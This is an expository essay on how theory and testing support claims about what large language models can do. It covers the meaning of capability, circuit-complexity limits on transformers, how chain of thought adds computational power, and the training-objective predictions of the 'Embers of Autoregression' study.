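# Theory and testing as grounds for claims about what large language models can do

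## What a claim about a model's abilities says and what could support it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the program predicts well how existing documents continue, and companies turn the result into chatbots, coding assistants and other products. Such a program accepts any request that someone can type, so people ask what it can do. The answers are capability claims, which state that a model can, reliably can, or cannot do a kind of task under stated conditions. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin use the example of OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam.

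People defend claims about a model's abilities on two main grounds. Some reason from theory about how developers build and train the model. Others give the model tasks and examine its output. A newer line of research examines the computation inside the trained model. These three approaches often seem to give conflicting results, and much of the conflict arises because people use the same words to make different claims. For example, people can mean different things when they say that a language model can multiply two whole numbers.

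### How a language model works

The program operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the pieces need not be meaningful. Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that GPT-3 receives 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". The model therefore doesn't receive numbers digit by digit, as a schoolchild does when adding in columns. They think this irregular splitting explains much of why language models struggle with long sums.

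Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture, a layout of the computation that is fixed before training. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it, weighted by relevance, and a small network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks the next token.

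A forward pass is one run of the network, from input to next token. The software then appends the new token to the text and runs the whole network again. Every pass goes through the same number of layers, whether the model is continuing a nursery rhyme or multiplying two twenty-digit numbers.

Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern what each layer does. They start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over billions of steps and often trillions of words. The result is a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as highly capable but hardly useful. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

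Developers train a language model further on examples of good responses, and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high score. In the best-known version, people rank the model's responses, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the score. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples of these "reasoning models".

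Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can read back as it continues. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example in which researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to calculate 62 × 79 by long multiplication. It wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4340, but added them up to 4858. After a round of reinforcement learning, it wrote the same partial products and the right total, 4898. Long multiplication splits a hard step into easy ones, which *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) lists as multiplying single digits, adding a carry, picking out a digit and attaching a digit on the left. Each written line becomes input to the model's later passes, so the text serves as working memory.

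Finally, developers can connect a model to tools. With a calculator or a code interpreter, the model only has to translate the question into a line of code, and ordinary software computes the product. All the software around a model in a test (the prompts, tools, memory handling and number of attempts) is called the harness.

### Four things that "can multiply" might mean

Call a particular choice of prompt, sampling rule and harness a set-up. Then someone who says that a model can or cannot multiply may have any of these in mind:

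- Single success: in some set-up, the model once gave the right product of two particular numbers.
- Reliability: in a stated set-up, the model gives the right product for at least, say, 99% of pairs drawn from a stated range.
- Universality: in a stated set-up, the model gives the right product for every pair in a class, for instance all pairs of whole numbers of any length.
- Impossibility: there is no set-up in which the model multiplies reliably.

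A transcript shows that a model succeeded once, and very little else. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It will eventually print 4898 in reply to 62 × 79, but nobody would say that it can multiply. The impossibility claim therefore has to deny that a model can succeed reliably, because even a random text generator will occasionally succeed.

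A large enough random sample from the stated range, run in the stated set-up, establishes reliability. If a model's true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so such a run is decent evidence that the rate is below 1%. But it is evidence only about the range sampled. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which reviews earlier tests of arithmetic, reports that accuracy drops quickly as the numbers get longer and the calculation needs more carries, and that a small change to the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one even when the model's output is not chosen at random.

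Whether testing can establish a universal claim depends on how many cases the claim covers. If the claim is that a model multiplies any two two-digit numbers correctly, there are 8,100 ordered pairs, and with a fixed prompt and no randomness a tester can run them all. For ten-digit numbers there are about 81 billion billion pairs, which is too many to run. For a class that large, and certainly for numbers of unlimited length, only a proof about the procedure the model carries out could establish the claim, although one wrong product would refute it.

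An impossibility claim also needs a proof, and the proof must cover every set-up, because there is always another one to try. A single set-up that works refutes the claim. Millière and Buckner point to proofs of roughly this kind from complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires, which show that transformers cannot solve some problems. They note that these limits hold as long as the architecture and the way the model generates its answer stay the same.

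Tests can show that a model does something, and they can refute a claim that it always or never does. Proving that a model always or never does something across an unlimited range of cases requires an argument from how the model works. Much of the disagreement between theorists and testers comes from people on each side using their own kind of evidence to support the other side's kind of claim.

### Which thing is multiplying?

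Each of the four claims is incomplete until we specify whether it applies to a single forward pass, the model with chain of thought, or the model with tools. Whether a model can do multiplication depends almost entirely on which of these we mean.

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), a work of learning theory, says that the memory a model needs to multiply grows with the square of the number of digits if it must answer directly, but stays essentially constant if it may write out steps. It also cites experiments in which models without chain of thought generally fail at multi-digit multiplication. Tests in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) fit the prediction. Models with little or no reasoning did very well on addition, but the non-reasoning ones did very poorly on multiplication, and results improved only when the researchers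 allowed many reasoning tokens. The models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

(Strictly, "no chain of thought" and "one forward pass" are different units as well. An answer that spans several tokens takes several passes even if the model writes no working, and later passes can use the digits already written.)

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a result computed by a code interpreter as exact by construction, but notes that the model must still turn the question into the right code. If the model writes 62 + 79, the interpreter will return exactly 141, whether or not that sum answers the question. The same paper reports that a Gemini model used 21.3 times as many tokens at the highest of Google's thinking settings as at the lowest, and did worse on some of the tasks. Anyone making a claim about "the model with chain of thought" should therefore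 state how much chain of thought it used.

Researchers differ on where a model ends and its surroundings begin. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) treat the base model, the deployed model and the model with tools as separate subjects with separate capabilities. They use the example of a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, and a tester who shakes the box should know which of the two is being tested. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function from tokens to scores as the model. They treat the prompt, the sampling rule and the software that splits text into tokens as background conditions, though they allow that sufficiently elaborate scaffolding makes a new model. They admit that the choice is largely conventional.

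Either convention works as long as an argument keeps to one. If a theorist says that one forward pass cannot multiply long numbers, and a tester reports that a chatbot with a code interpreter multiplies them perfectly, both may be right, and neither has given the other a reason to change their mind.

### What "can" adds to "does"

Even if everyone agrees on the unit, a model can fail a test of something it can do, or pass a test of something it can't. Harding and Sharadin begin with what they take to be the working view among practitioners, that a model can do something if there is some set of background conditions in which it does so reliably. This view accommodates a model that fails because of a bad prompt, since a better prompt may exist. But it also counts successes that don't show the ability. If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34, the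 correct output is no evidence that the model can add. A more realistic case is a model that memorised the answers to a test during training.

Their repair adapts an old view from the philosophy of free will, that abilities are dispositions to do what one intends to do. Vetter (2019), in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, traces this view back at least to G. E. Moore. On its simplest version, a woman can swim if she would swim were she to try. On Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis of model abilities, a model can multiply if, in some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across multiplication questions when it "tries" to multiply.

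"Tries" is an odd word to use of a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves abilities for agents and grants mere objects only dispositions and the like, as a glass is disposed to break when struck. Harding and Sharadin do not need to settle whether a model is an agent, because they ask for much less than a will. A model tries to multiply, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at multiplying. They offer a behavioural test for this with two parts:

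1. The output changes when the tester changes something relevant to the task. Replace 23 with 24 in the addition question and the answer should move.
2. The output stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. Replace "what is 23 + 34?" with "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" and the answer should not move.

The model told to print 57 fails the first part, and a model told to print a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even when it prints 57. A model can also attempt a task and get it wrong. Qwen3-8B's answer of 4858 for 62 × 79 looks like a failed attempt at multiplication, since the partial products are exactly the ones needed.

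To apply this analysis, a tester generates many questions, runs them under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under some of those conditions. A raw score combines how often a model attempts a task with how often its attempts succeed, and this procedure separates the two. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt mainly get a model to attempt the right task. Chain of thought raises its chance of success once it attempts the task. Reinforcement learning from human rankings mostly makes a model less likely to attempt what people dislike, and leaves the underlying ability unchanged.

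Proponents of the behavioural test concede that it has several limits. It cannot distinguish two procedures that give the same outputs under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant, in which case the second part of the test cannot be applied. Behaviour alone also never fully settles which explanation is best, so they expect that some cases will require examining the model's internals.

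A harder problem arises when a model cannot try. Developers might train a model so thoroughly against multiplication that no prompt gets it to make an attempt. (Harding and Sharadin's example is hate speech.) It may still be true that the model would multiply correctly if it tried, but it cannot try, and most people would say that the training had removed the ability. The procedure does not help here, because the tester discards non-attempts and so has nothing to score. Philosophers know the human version of this problem well, in which a person would do something if she tried but is unable to try.

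Harding and Sharadin have a possible amendment, taken from Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that some action be practically available to the model such that, if the model tried it, it would typically end up multiplying. For a program that produces text, they propose that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to output a string that counts as doing it. The perfectly suppressed model then counts as unable, which seems right. But this probability comes in degrees and depends on the prompt. A model that makes an attempt once in a million runs is neither clearly able nor clearly unable, and saying that it is unable under every prompt is an impossibility claim, which is hard to support. This hardly matters for multiplication, since attempts are easy to get, but it matters a good deal for abilities that developers deliberately suppress, where poor elicitation (a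 weak effort to get the model's best performance) can be mistaken for inability.

### Why generality makes the problem hard

Claims about what language models can do are harder to support than a bridge's load rating. When an engineer rates a bridge for vehicles of up to 40 tonnes, the rating covers a definite range of loads. Engineers can use mechanics to predict the stress in each girder and the sag of the deck for any load in that range. A crew can then park loaded lorries on the deck and compare the actual sag with the prediction. Theory and test cover the same range and both treat load as the quantity that matters. Loads can also be ranked, so a sound deck that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30.

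Voudouris and colleagues want to measure models in a similar way. They define a capability as a disposition, a fact about how the probability of success changes as the task grows more demanding. They write this as p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour of interest, π the properties of the task and its context, and θ the properties of the system. For a bridge, π is mainly load, but they say no mature theory specifies what belongs in π for a language model.

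Arithmetic problems are about the easiest to rank by expected difficulty, because a tester can count digits, steps and carries before running anything. Even so, a model can score higher on problems that should be harder. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorts arithmetic problems by their pattern of carries. Three versions of a model scored between 96.8% and 100% on problems where a carry runs through every digit, which should be the hard ones, but between 65.6% and 73.8% on problems whose digits suggest a long carry without producing one.

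Arithmetic is only one of the tasks people can give a language model. Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could give an appropriate answer to whatever anyone said in its presence, a passage that opens Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey. Language models at least accept whatever anyone says, and they are general in the sense that their inputs can include nearly every task a person can put into words. Nobody has a formal definition of a good condolence letter from which to prove that a transformer can or cannot write one, and testers can't draw a random sample from all possible requests because no list of them exists. Harding and Sharadin observe that most abilities people care about have no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), so evaluators infer them from scores on something else. Whether those scores measure the ability in question, which psychologists call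 construct validity, is an open question each time. Every claim that goes beyond the few well-defined tasks covered by theory and the few samples covered by tests therefore needs further argument.

The main positions differ over which inferences about a model's abilities are safe. Those who reason from the architecture hold that the fixed layout of the computation sets limits that training cannot remove. Those who reason from the training objective hold that one can foresee how a model will succeed and fail from the fact that it was trained to predict text. Proponents of scaling hold that a model's size, training data and training computation predict how able it will be. Defenders of testing hold that performance on tasks is the evidence that counts, even when it contradicts theory. Researchers who study a model's internals hold that only the computation behind an answer can show whether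 the next answer will also be right.

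## The case for reasoning from the architecture

A test of a language model covers only the inputs tried and the weights from one training run, whereas a proof about the architecture can cover every input and every setting of the weights. Training only chooses the weights, so if no setting of them solves a task, no current or future model with that architecture can learn it, whatever the data or budget.

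Theorists use "expressivity" to mean whether some setting of an architecture's weights would solve a task. Proofs about expressivity typically assume a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision, and a single forward pass. A proof no longer applies if a developer changes any of these conditions, so most of the debate about these results is over whether real models meet them.

### Why a forward pass is a shallow circuit

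The main result comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), which compares transformers with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. It takes bits as input, and each gate computes a simple function (AND, OR, NOT) of the input bits or the outputs of earlier gates until the circuit produces an answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Depth corresponds to time, because gates on the same level can all compute at once, but a gate can't compute until the gates that feed into it have finished. A single circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n.

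TC0 is the class of problems that a family can solve if its depth stays constant however long the input gets, its size grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and it may use threshold gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. Without threshold gates the class shrinks to AC0, which provably cannot decide whether most of the bits in a string are 1, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, recount. (The families also have to be uniform, meaning that one simple program can print the circuit for any length. Otherwise someone could build the answers to uncomputable problems into the circuits.)

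Merrill and Sabharwal assume a transformer with a fixed number of layers, d, in which every intermediate value takes at most c log n bits, for some constant c and logarithms to base 2. For GPT-3's 2,048-token inputs, log n is 11. A few multiples of that is enough for a vector to point to any position in the text, and too little for it to store the whole text. They then build a circuit that does what the transformer does:

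1. Any function of c log n bits can be a look-up table. Only 2 to the power of c log n inputs exist, which is n to the power of c, so the circuit can have one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each bit of output. Counting the NOT gates at the front, the depth is 3.
2. Converting each token and its position into the first vector takes one look-up, of depth 3.
3. In each layer, attention scores the vector at one position against the vectors at the others. Every score is a look-up of depth 3, and the circuit computes them all side by side.
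4. To turn scores into weights, the circuit must add up n of them. Threshold gates can do this in a constant depth, which we can call s.
5. Multiplying each vector by its weight takes another look-up of depth 3, adding the n results takes depth s again, and the small network that follows attention takes a last look-up of depth 3.

One layer therefore has a depth of 9 + 2s, and the whole transformer has a depth of 3 + (9 + 2s)d. This depth does not depend on n, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper, and everything that one forward pass can compute lies in TC0.

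Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the TC0 ceiling also holds for vectors whose length grows as a power of n. This matters because real vectors hold thousands of numbers, far more than a few multiples of log n bits. The paper also proves a lower ceiling, AC0, for transformers whose numbers have a constant number of bits. This case is arguably more realistic, because real models use 16 or 32 bits per number however long the text is.

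Transformers have this limit because they process all positions in parallel, the same feature that made them successful by letting developers train them on so much text. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. If so, adding parameters and data will not remove the limits.

So far this shows only that whatever a forward pass does is in TC0. To conclude that it cannot do a particular task, we need a task outside TC0. The usual candidates come from NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with log n. NC1 contains TC0, and complexity theorists widely believe that it is larger, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even proved that TC0 differs from PTIME, the class of everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the two were equal, the TC0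 bound would rule out almost nothing that people care about. Few experts expect this, but every claim in this part of the theory that a forward pass cannot do some task depends on an unproven conjecture.

### Following five objects through many shuffles

The standard example of a task believed to lie outside TC0 is tracking the order of five objects. Given the objects in a row, ABCDE, and a list of instructions that each rearrange the row, the task is to find the final order.

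Suppose the first instruction is to swap the first two objects and the second is to move the last object to the front. The row ABCDE becomes BACDE, then EBACD. If the instructions are reversed, it becomes EABCD, then AEBCD. The order of the instructions matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. Counting, which threshold gates do well, would be enough if there were only two objects and one possible swap, because an even number of swaps restores the original order.

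A person with a pencil finds the game easy at any length. There are only 120 possible arrangements, and each instruction turns the current one into the next. But this method takes as many steps in sequence as there are instructions, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. The obvious parallel method is to merge neighbouring instructions into one combined shuffle, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. It takes 10 rounds for 1,024 instructions and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it does grow. For five objects, finding the final arrangement is as hard as anything in NC1, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. (Five is where this begins. The shuffles of four or fewer objects have a simpler algebraic structure, which constant-depth threshold circuits can exploit.)

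The theorem doesn't establish how long the list must be before a given model fails. If a network needed two layers for each round of merging, 40 layers would allow 20 rounds, enough for about a million instructions, which is more than most models can read at once. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their limits apply when the input is long enough, and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when it is short.

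In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers cannot recognise parity (whether a string contains an even number of ones) or balanced brackets. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) notes that these limits seem to apply only to unrealistically large inputs, and that other researchers have since demonstrated transformers that compute these functions reliably for all practical purposes.

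### Tasks that the circuit bound does not forbid

Constant-depth threshold circuits (TC0) can multiply two whole numbers of any length, a textbook result. The TC0 bound therefore does not explain why models that answer directly do badly at long multiplication.

A limit on evaluating arbitrary circuits may not explain why transformers fail at multiplication. Peng and colleagues show that a multi-layer transformer needs only a logarithmic amount of working memory, and infer, under standard conjectures, that it cannot evaluate arbitrary circuits. They describe multiplication as an example of circuit evaluation, and offer the theorem as a large part of the explanation for failures on such tasks. But the theorem is about a network that must handle any circuit described to it. Multiplication needs only one particular circuit for each input length, and evaluating a particular circuit can be much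 easier than solving the general problem.

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lists multi-digit addition among the tasks a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute in a single pass, but adding two numbers is in AC0, the weaker class. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right produces one (its digits sum to at least 10) and every column in between passes it on (its digits sum to at least 9). A circuit can check all pairs of columns at once with a few levels of AND and OR gates, however long the numbers are. If a model gets long additions wrong, the cause is something other than its fixed depth, perhaps its tokenization or training.

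### How much one attention layer can pass on

Peng and colleagues also give a numerical bound that does not depend on any conjecture. Suppose a prompt gives the mother of each of n people ("the mother of John is Helen"), then the profession of each of n possible mothers ("Helen is a doctor"), and asks for the profession of John's mother. Mathematicians call this composing two functions. A single attention layer has to produce the answer at the token "John".

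The difficulty is that the layer gathers information from both lists at once. When it draws on the list of professions, the vector for "John" does not yet contain the fact that his mother is Helen, so whatever the layer takes from that list must work for any mother he might have had.

We can count how much it takes. The layer has H attention heads, which are copies of the mechanism working side by side. Each head outputs a weighted average, that is, a sum of d numbers divided by a total weight. The list of professions contributes d numbers to the top of the fraction and one to the bottom, each with p bits, which makes H(d+1)p bits over all the heads. (Here d is the length of a head's output, not the number of layers.) If there are n possible professions, someone can fill in the list in n to the power of n ways, and it takes n log n bits to say which. So whenever

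H(d+1)p < n log n

two different lists must make the same contribution. The layer then gives the same answer for both, and it is wrong for one of them if John's mother is a person on whom they differ. If R is the shortfall, n log n − H(d+1)p, then the layer errs on at least R/(3n log n) of random cases.

For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 96 × 129 × 16, or 198,144 bits. The right side, n log n, exceeds this above about 14,350 people. With 20,000 people, n log n is about 285,750, which is about 87,600 more than the left side, so the layer must get at least 10% of questions wrong. The prompt would then contain 40,000 sentences. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error for family trees of ordinary size, and that minimum stays below a third however large the tree is.

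It also covers only one layer. With a second layer, the network can first find Helen and then look up her profession. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) prove a related limit for deeper networks. They divide the prompt among several players and treat each layer as one round of messages between them. They show that a task remains hard if the number of functions it chains together grows with the number of layers. They needed a new method of proof because the counting argument for a single layer fails when there are several.

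### What chain of thought changes

Merrill and Sabharwal said in 2022 that a model which reads its own earlier output falls outside their formal setup. Most current models do this when they write a chain of thought. In the shuffling game, the model can write BACDE, then EBACD, and continue down the list. Each line depends only on the previous arrangement and the next instruction. The model has no more layers than before, but it runs through them once per token, so the number of steps it can take in sequence grows with the length of the text.

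Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much power this adds. Write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve if it writes t intermediate tokens, where t may depend on the input length n. Their result is that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

and that CoT(t) also lies, up to logarithmic factors, inside TIME(t² + n²). Here TIME and SPACE are the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within that many steps or that much memory. So t written tokens are worth at least t steps of a simple computer, and at most about t² + n² steps. What this means depends on how fast t grows.

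| Tokens written, for an input of n tokens | What transformers can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the five-object shuffles |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,024 tokens, a chain of thought with log n steps has 10 steps, and one with n squared steps has about a million. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic chain would help. They also doubt that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is practical, although a quadratic number is enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links.

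Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They prove that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit of T gates can. This holds even if the transformer stores each number in a constant number of bits, provided the dimension of its vectors grows with log n, where n is the input length. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as combining a series of shuffles, and the ones that wrote out their steps did far better.

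These positive results are less certain to apply to real models than the limits are. The limits hold for ordinary transformers, but Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs an idealised form of attention that splits its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. It also needs slight changes to how the layers mask and rescale their inputs.

The architectural argument still applies to models that use chain of thought, but in a weaker form. A theorist can no longer say that a language model cannot follow a long series of shuffles, only that, if TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer can follow series of every length while writing only about log n tokens. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs a chain whose length grows at least as fast as the square root of n/(Hdp) to apply one function repeatedly. Claims like these give a minimum chain length for an answer, which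 is useful because chain of thought costs money, and a provider that caps it may be putting some tasks out of reach.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of the chain of thought. People sometimes cite this property, called Turing completeness, as proof that language models can in principle do anything a computer can. Kolaitis and Sengupta list several versions of the theorem, including one from 2026 for standard attention with logarithmic precision.

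The proofs work by construction. A Turing machine moves a head along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The mathematician chooses weights so that, at each token, the transformer adds up all the past movements of the head to find where it is now, looks back to the last time the head was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that any trained model has them, and there is no particular reason to expect training on web pages and human rankings to produce them. The theorem also assumes unlimited text, while real models have a maximum length. The Turing-completeness of transformers is therefore not enough to show that GPT-4 can do a particular task.

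Learnability is whether training on realistic data would find weights that solve a task. Proofs about expressivity, which concern only whether such weights exist, better support claims about what models cannot do than claims about what they can. If no such weights exist, training cannot find them, so a proof of impossibility applies to every trained model that meets the proof's assumptions. A proof of possibility gives little information about any particular model, because training may miss weights that do exist.

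In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories with experiments and found that predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. They explain that predictions that a task is easy tend to rest on hand-designed weights. Even a correct prediction of failure can be made for the wrong reason. In their experiments, transformers could not fit even their training data on parity, although the task is in TC0. Altabaa et al. attribute this to an obstacle in training rather than a limit on what the architecture can express.

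### An argument that proves too much

Some architectural arguments are simpler. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues in a few pages that language models, and agents built on them, will unavoidably give wrong answers to tasks that require more than a certain amount of computation.

One argument from the architecture starts with the number of operations a model performs. For an input of N tokens and vectors of length d, attention takes on the order of N²·d operations, whatever the input contains. By one measurement, a small Llama model performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any input of 17 tokens. On this argument, if a prompt describes a task that needs more than N²·d operations, the model must fail or be right only by accident, because a task can't be finished in fewer steps than it needs.

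N²·d measures the computation needed to produce one token. A model that writes a thousand tokens runs the network a thousand times, so the total computation grows with the length of the answer. The paper's first example, listing every string of k tokens from a set of n tokens, therefore fails. The list is exponentially long, but a model writing it would have a full forward pass for every token. It would run out of room or money long before it ran out of computation per token. The paper also claims that a model cannot correctly say how many such strings there are. But the number is n to the power of k, which can be calculated without listing the strings, just as 2 to the power of 10 can be worked out as 1,024.

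Their proof then rests on the time-hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. The theorem is that, given sufficiently more time, a computer can solve some problems that it cannot solve with less. This doesn't show that matrix multiplication, route planning or any other task that someone might put in a prompt is one of those problems. To show that a particular task needs more than a given amount of time, one must prove that no method solves it within that time, and such proofs are rare. Sikka and Sikka instead give the running time of one familiar method. For matrices they use the schoolbook method, which takes about n³ steps, even though mathematicians have known faster ones since the 1960s.

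The matrix multiplication example fails under the paper's own formula, which allows N²·d operations per token for a prompt of N tokens and vectors of length d. Two n×n matrices have 2n² entries, and each entry takes up at least one token in the prompt. So N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d, which is always more than the n³ multiplications the schoolbook method needs. If n is 100, that method needs a million multiplications. The prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, so with vectors of length 1,000 the formula allows at least 400 billion operations for the first token of the answer alone. A model may still multiply the matrices incorrectly, but the bound gives no reason to expect an error. The paper says the trouble begins when the dimensions of the matrices exceed the size of the model's vocabulary, which has no evident bearing on the matter. With a vocabulary of 100,000, matrices of that size would fill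 at least 20 billion tokens, more than any model could take as input.

Sikka and Sikka use the travelling salesperson problem to argue against relying on agents to check each other's work. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, a checker that compares it with every alternative has to consider 19!/2 routes, about 6 × 10^16. But they reach this figure by ruling out shortcuts. A standard method from the 1960s, Held-Karp, needs roughly 20² × 2^20 steps, about 420 million, which is a small fraction of the operations that Sikka and Sikka's Llama model performs for a single token. With hundreds of cities the problem is hard in general, but this is true for every computer, so it isn't evidence of a limit specific to transformers.

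One part of the argument holds up. If a task really needs more than N²·d operations, a model that must answer in a single token cannot compute the answer. The circuit results are stronger because they are about sequential steps, and a forward pass can perform many operations but only a few in sequence.

Sikka and Sikka say that intuitively they don't believe reasoning models escape the limit. Their first reason is that each token still takes the same amount of computation, while the task may require more. This repeats the original mistake and conflicts with proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Li and colleagues that a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes. Their second reason is that the token budget is far smaller than many complex tasks require, and they cite a study in which Apple researchers found that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on larger puzzles. This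 is a fair practical point, but it makes the limit depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to write rather than on N²·d. They also grant that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". It is hard to see why the same would not be true of several passes through one model, each using the output of the last.

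## The case for reasoning from the training objective

Proofs about the architecture establish limits on what any setting of the weights could do, but they don't show which weights a particular model will have. Training determines the weights, and it favours those that predict a particular body of text well. Someone who knows the objective and the data should therefore be able to predict where the model will make mistakes before testing it.

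Biologists reason about animals in this way. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, give the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. One would expect it to have a good spatial memory, and in experiments it does better than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on buried seeds. The same reasoning predicts flaws. The human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, and people who walk on two get back pain. McCoy and colleagues look for the equivalent of back pain in language models, meaning errors that arise when people use a predictor of internet text for something else. (Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each word from the words before it.)

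### How probability affects tasks that have one right answer

"Embers of Autoregression" makes three predictions. A model will do better on a task that is common in its training text than on a rare one of equal difficulty. It will do better when the right answer is a probable string of words. It will also do better when the input is probable, though this effect should be weaker. The effects should appear even in tasks such as decoding a cipher, where only one answer is right and it shouldn't matter how ordinary that answer sounds.

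The first prediction follows from the fact that networks usually improve with more examples. The second needs an argument. A model that decodes a message is looking for the output with the highest P(output | input), and by Bayes' rule this is the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well a candidate fits the coded message, and the second is how common the candidate is as text. If a network had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong decoding and the second would make no difference. But a trained network only approximates the first factor and rarely sets it to exactly zero. If a wrong decoding fits the message a hundred times worse than the right one but is a thousand times more common as English, the product of the two factors is higher for the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system good at predicting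 text should behave as if it multiplied these factors, not that the network does so.

"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. All 25 possible shifts call for the same procedure, so a person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would have no trouble with 2. But people use some shifts far more than others. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with each of the other shifts, although every prompt named the shift and included a worked example.

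GPT-4 showed similar gaps on other pairs of tasks:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join one letter from each word | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 × n + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 × n + 31 | 0% |
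| Encode a sentence in Pig Latin | Add "-ay" to each word | 39% | Add "-uv" instead | 13% |

GPT-4 sorted lists of numbers about equally well in both directions, scoring 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting backwards does not seem to be harder in itself. In the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, people mention those two orders about equally often, but they mention alphabetical order some 150 times as often as its reverse. Splitting words into tokens cannot be the main cause either, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a thousand single-token words correctly.

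GPT-4 was less accurate when the correct answer was less probable text. Its accuracy at decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places was 51% on sentences from a news site, but 13% after unlikely words were swapped in and the result was shuffled. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% to 53% with the same changes. The wrong answers were often fluent. Given a coded sentence about something not going exactly as planned, GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." In a counting example, it correctly counted 30 letters, but it also answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 is much more common in text. The probability of the input mattered less, as predicted. GPT-4 encoded 21% of probable sentences correctly and 11% of improbable ones.

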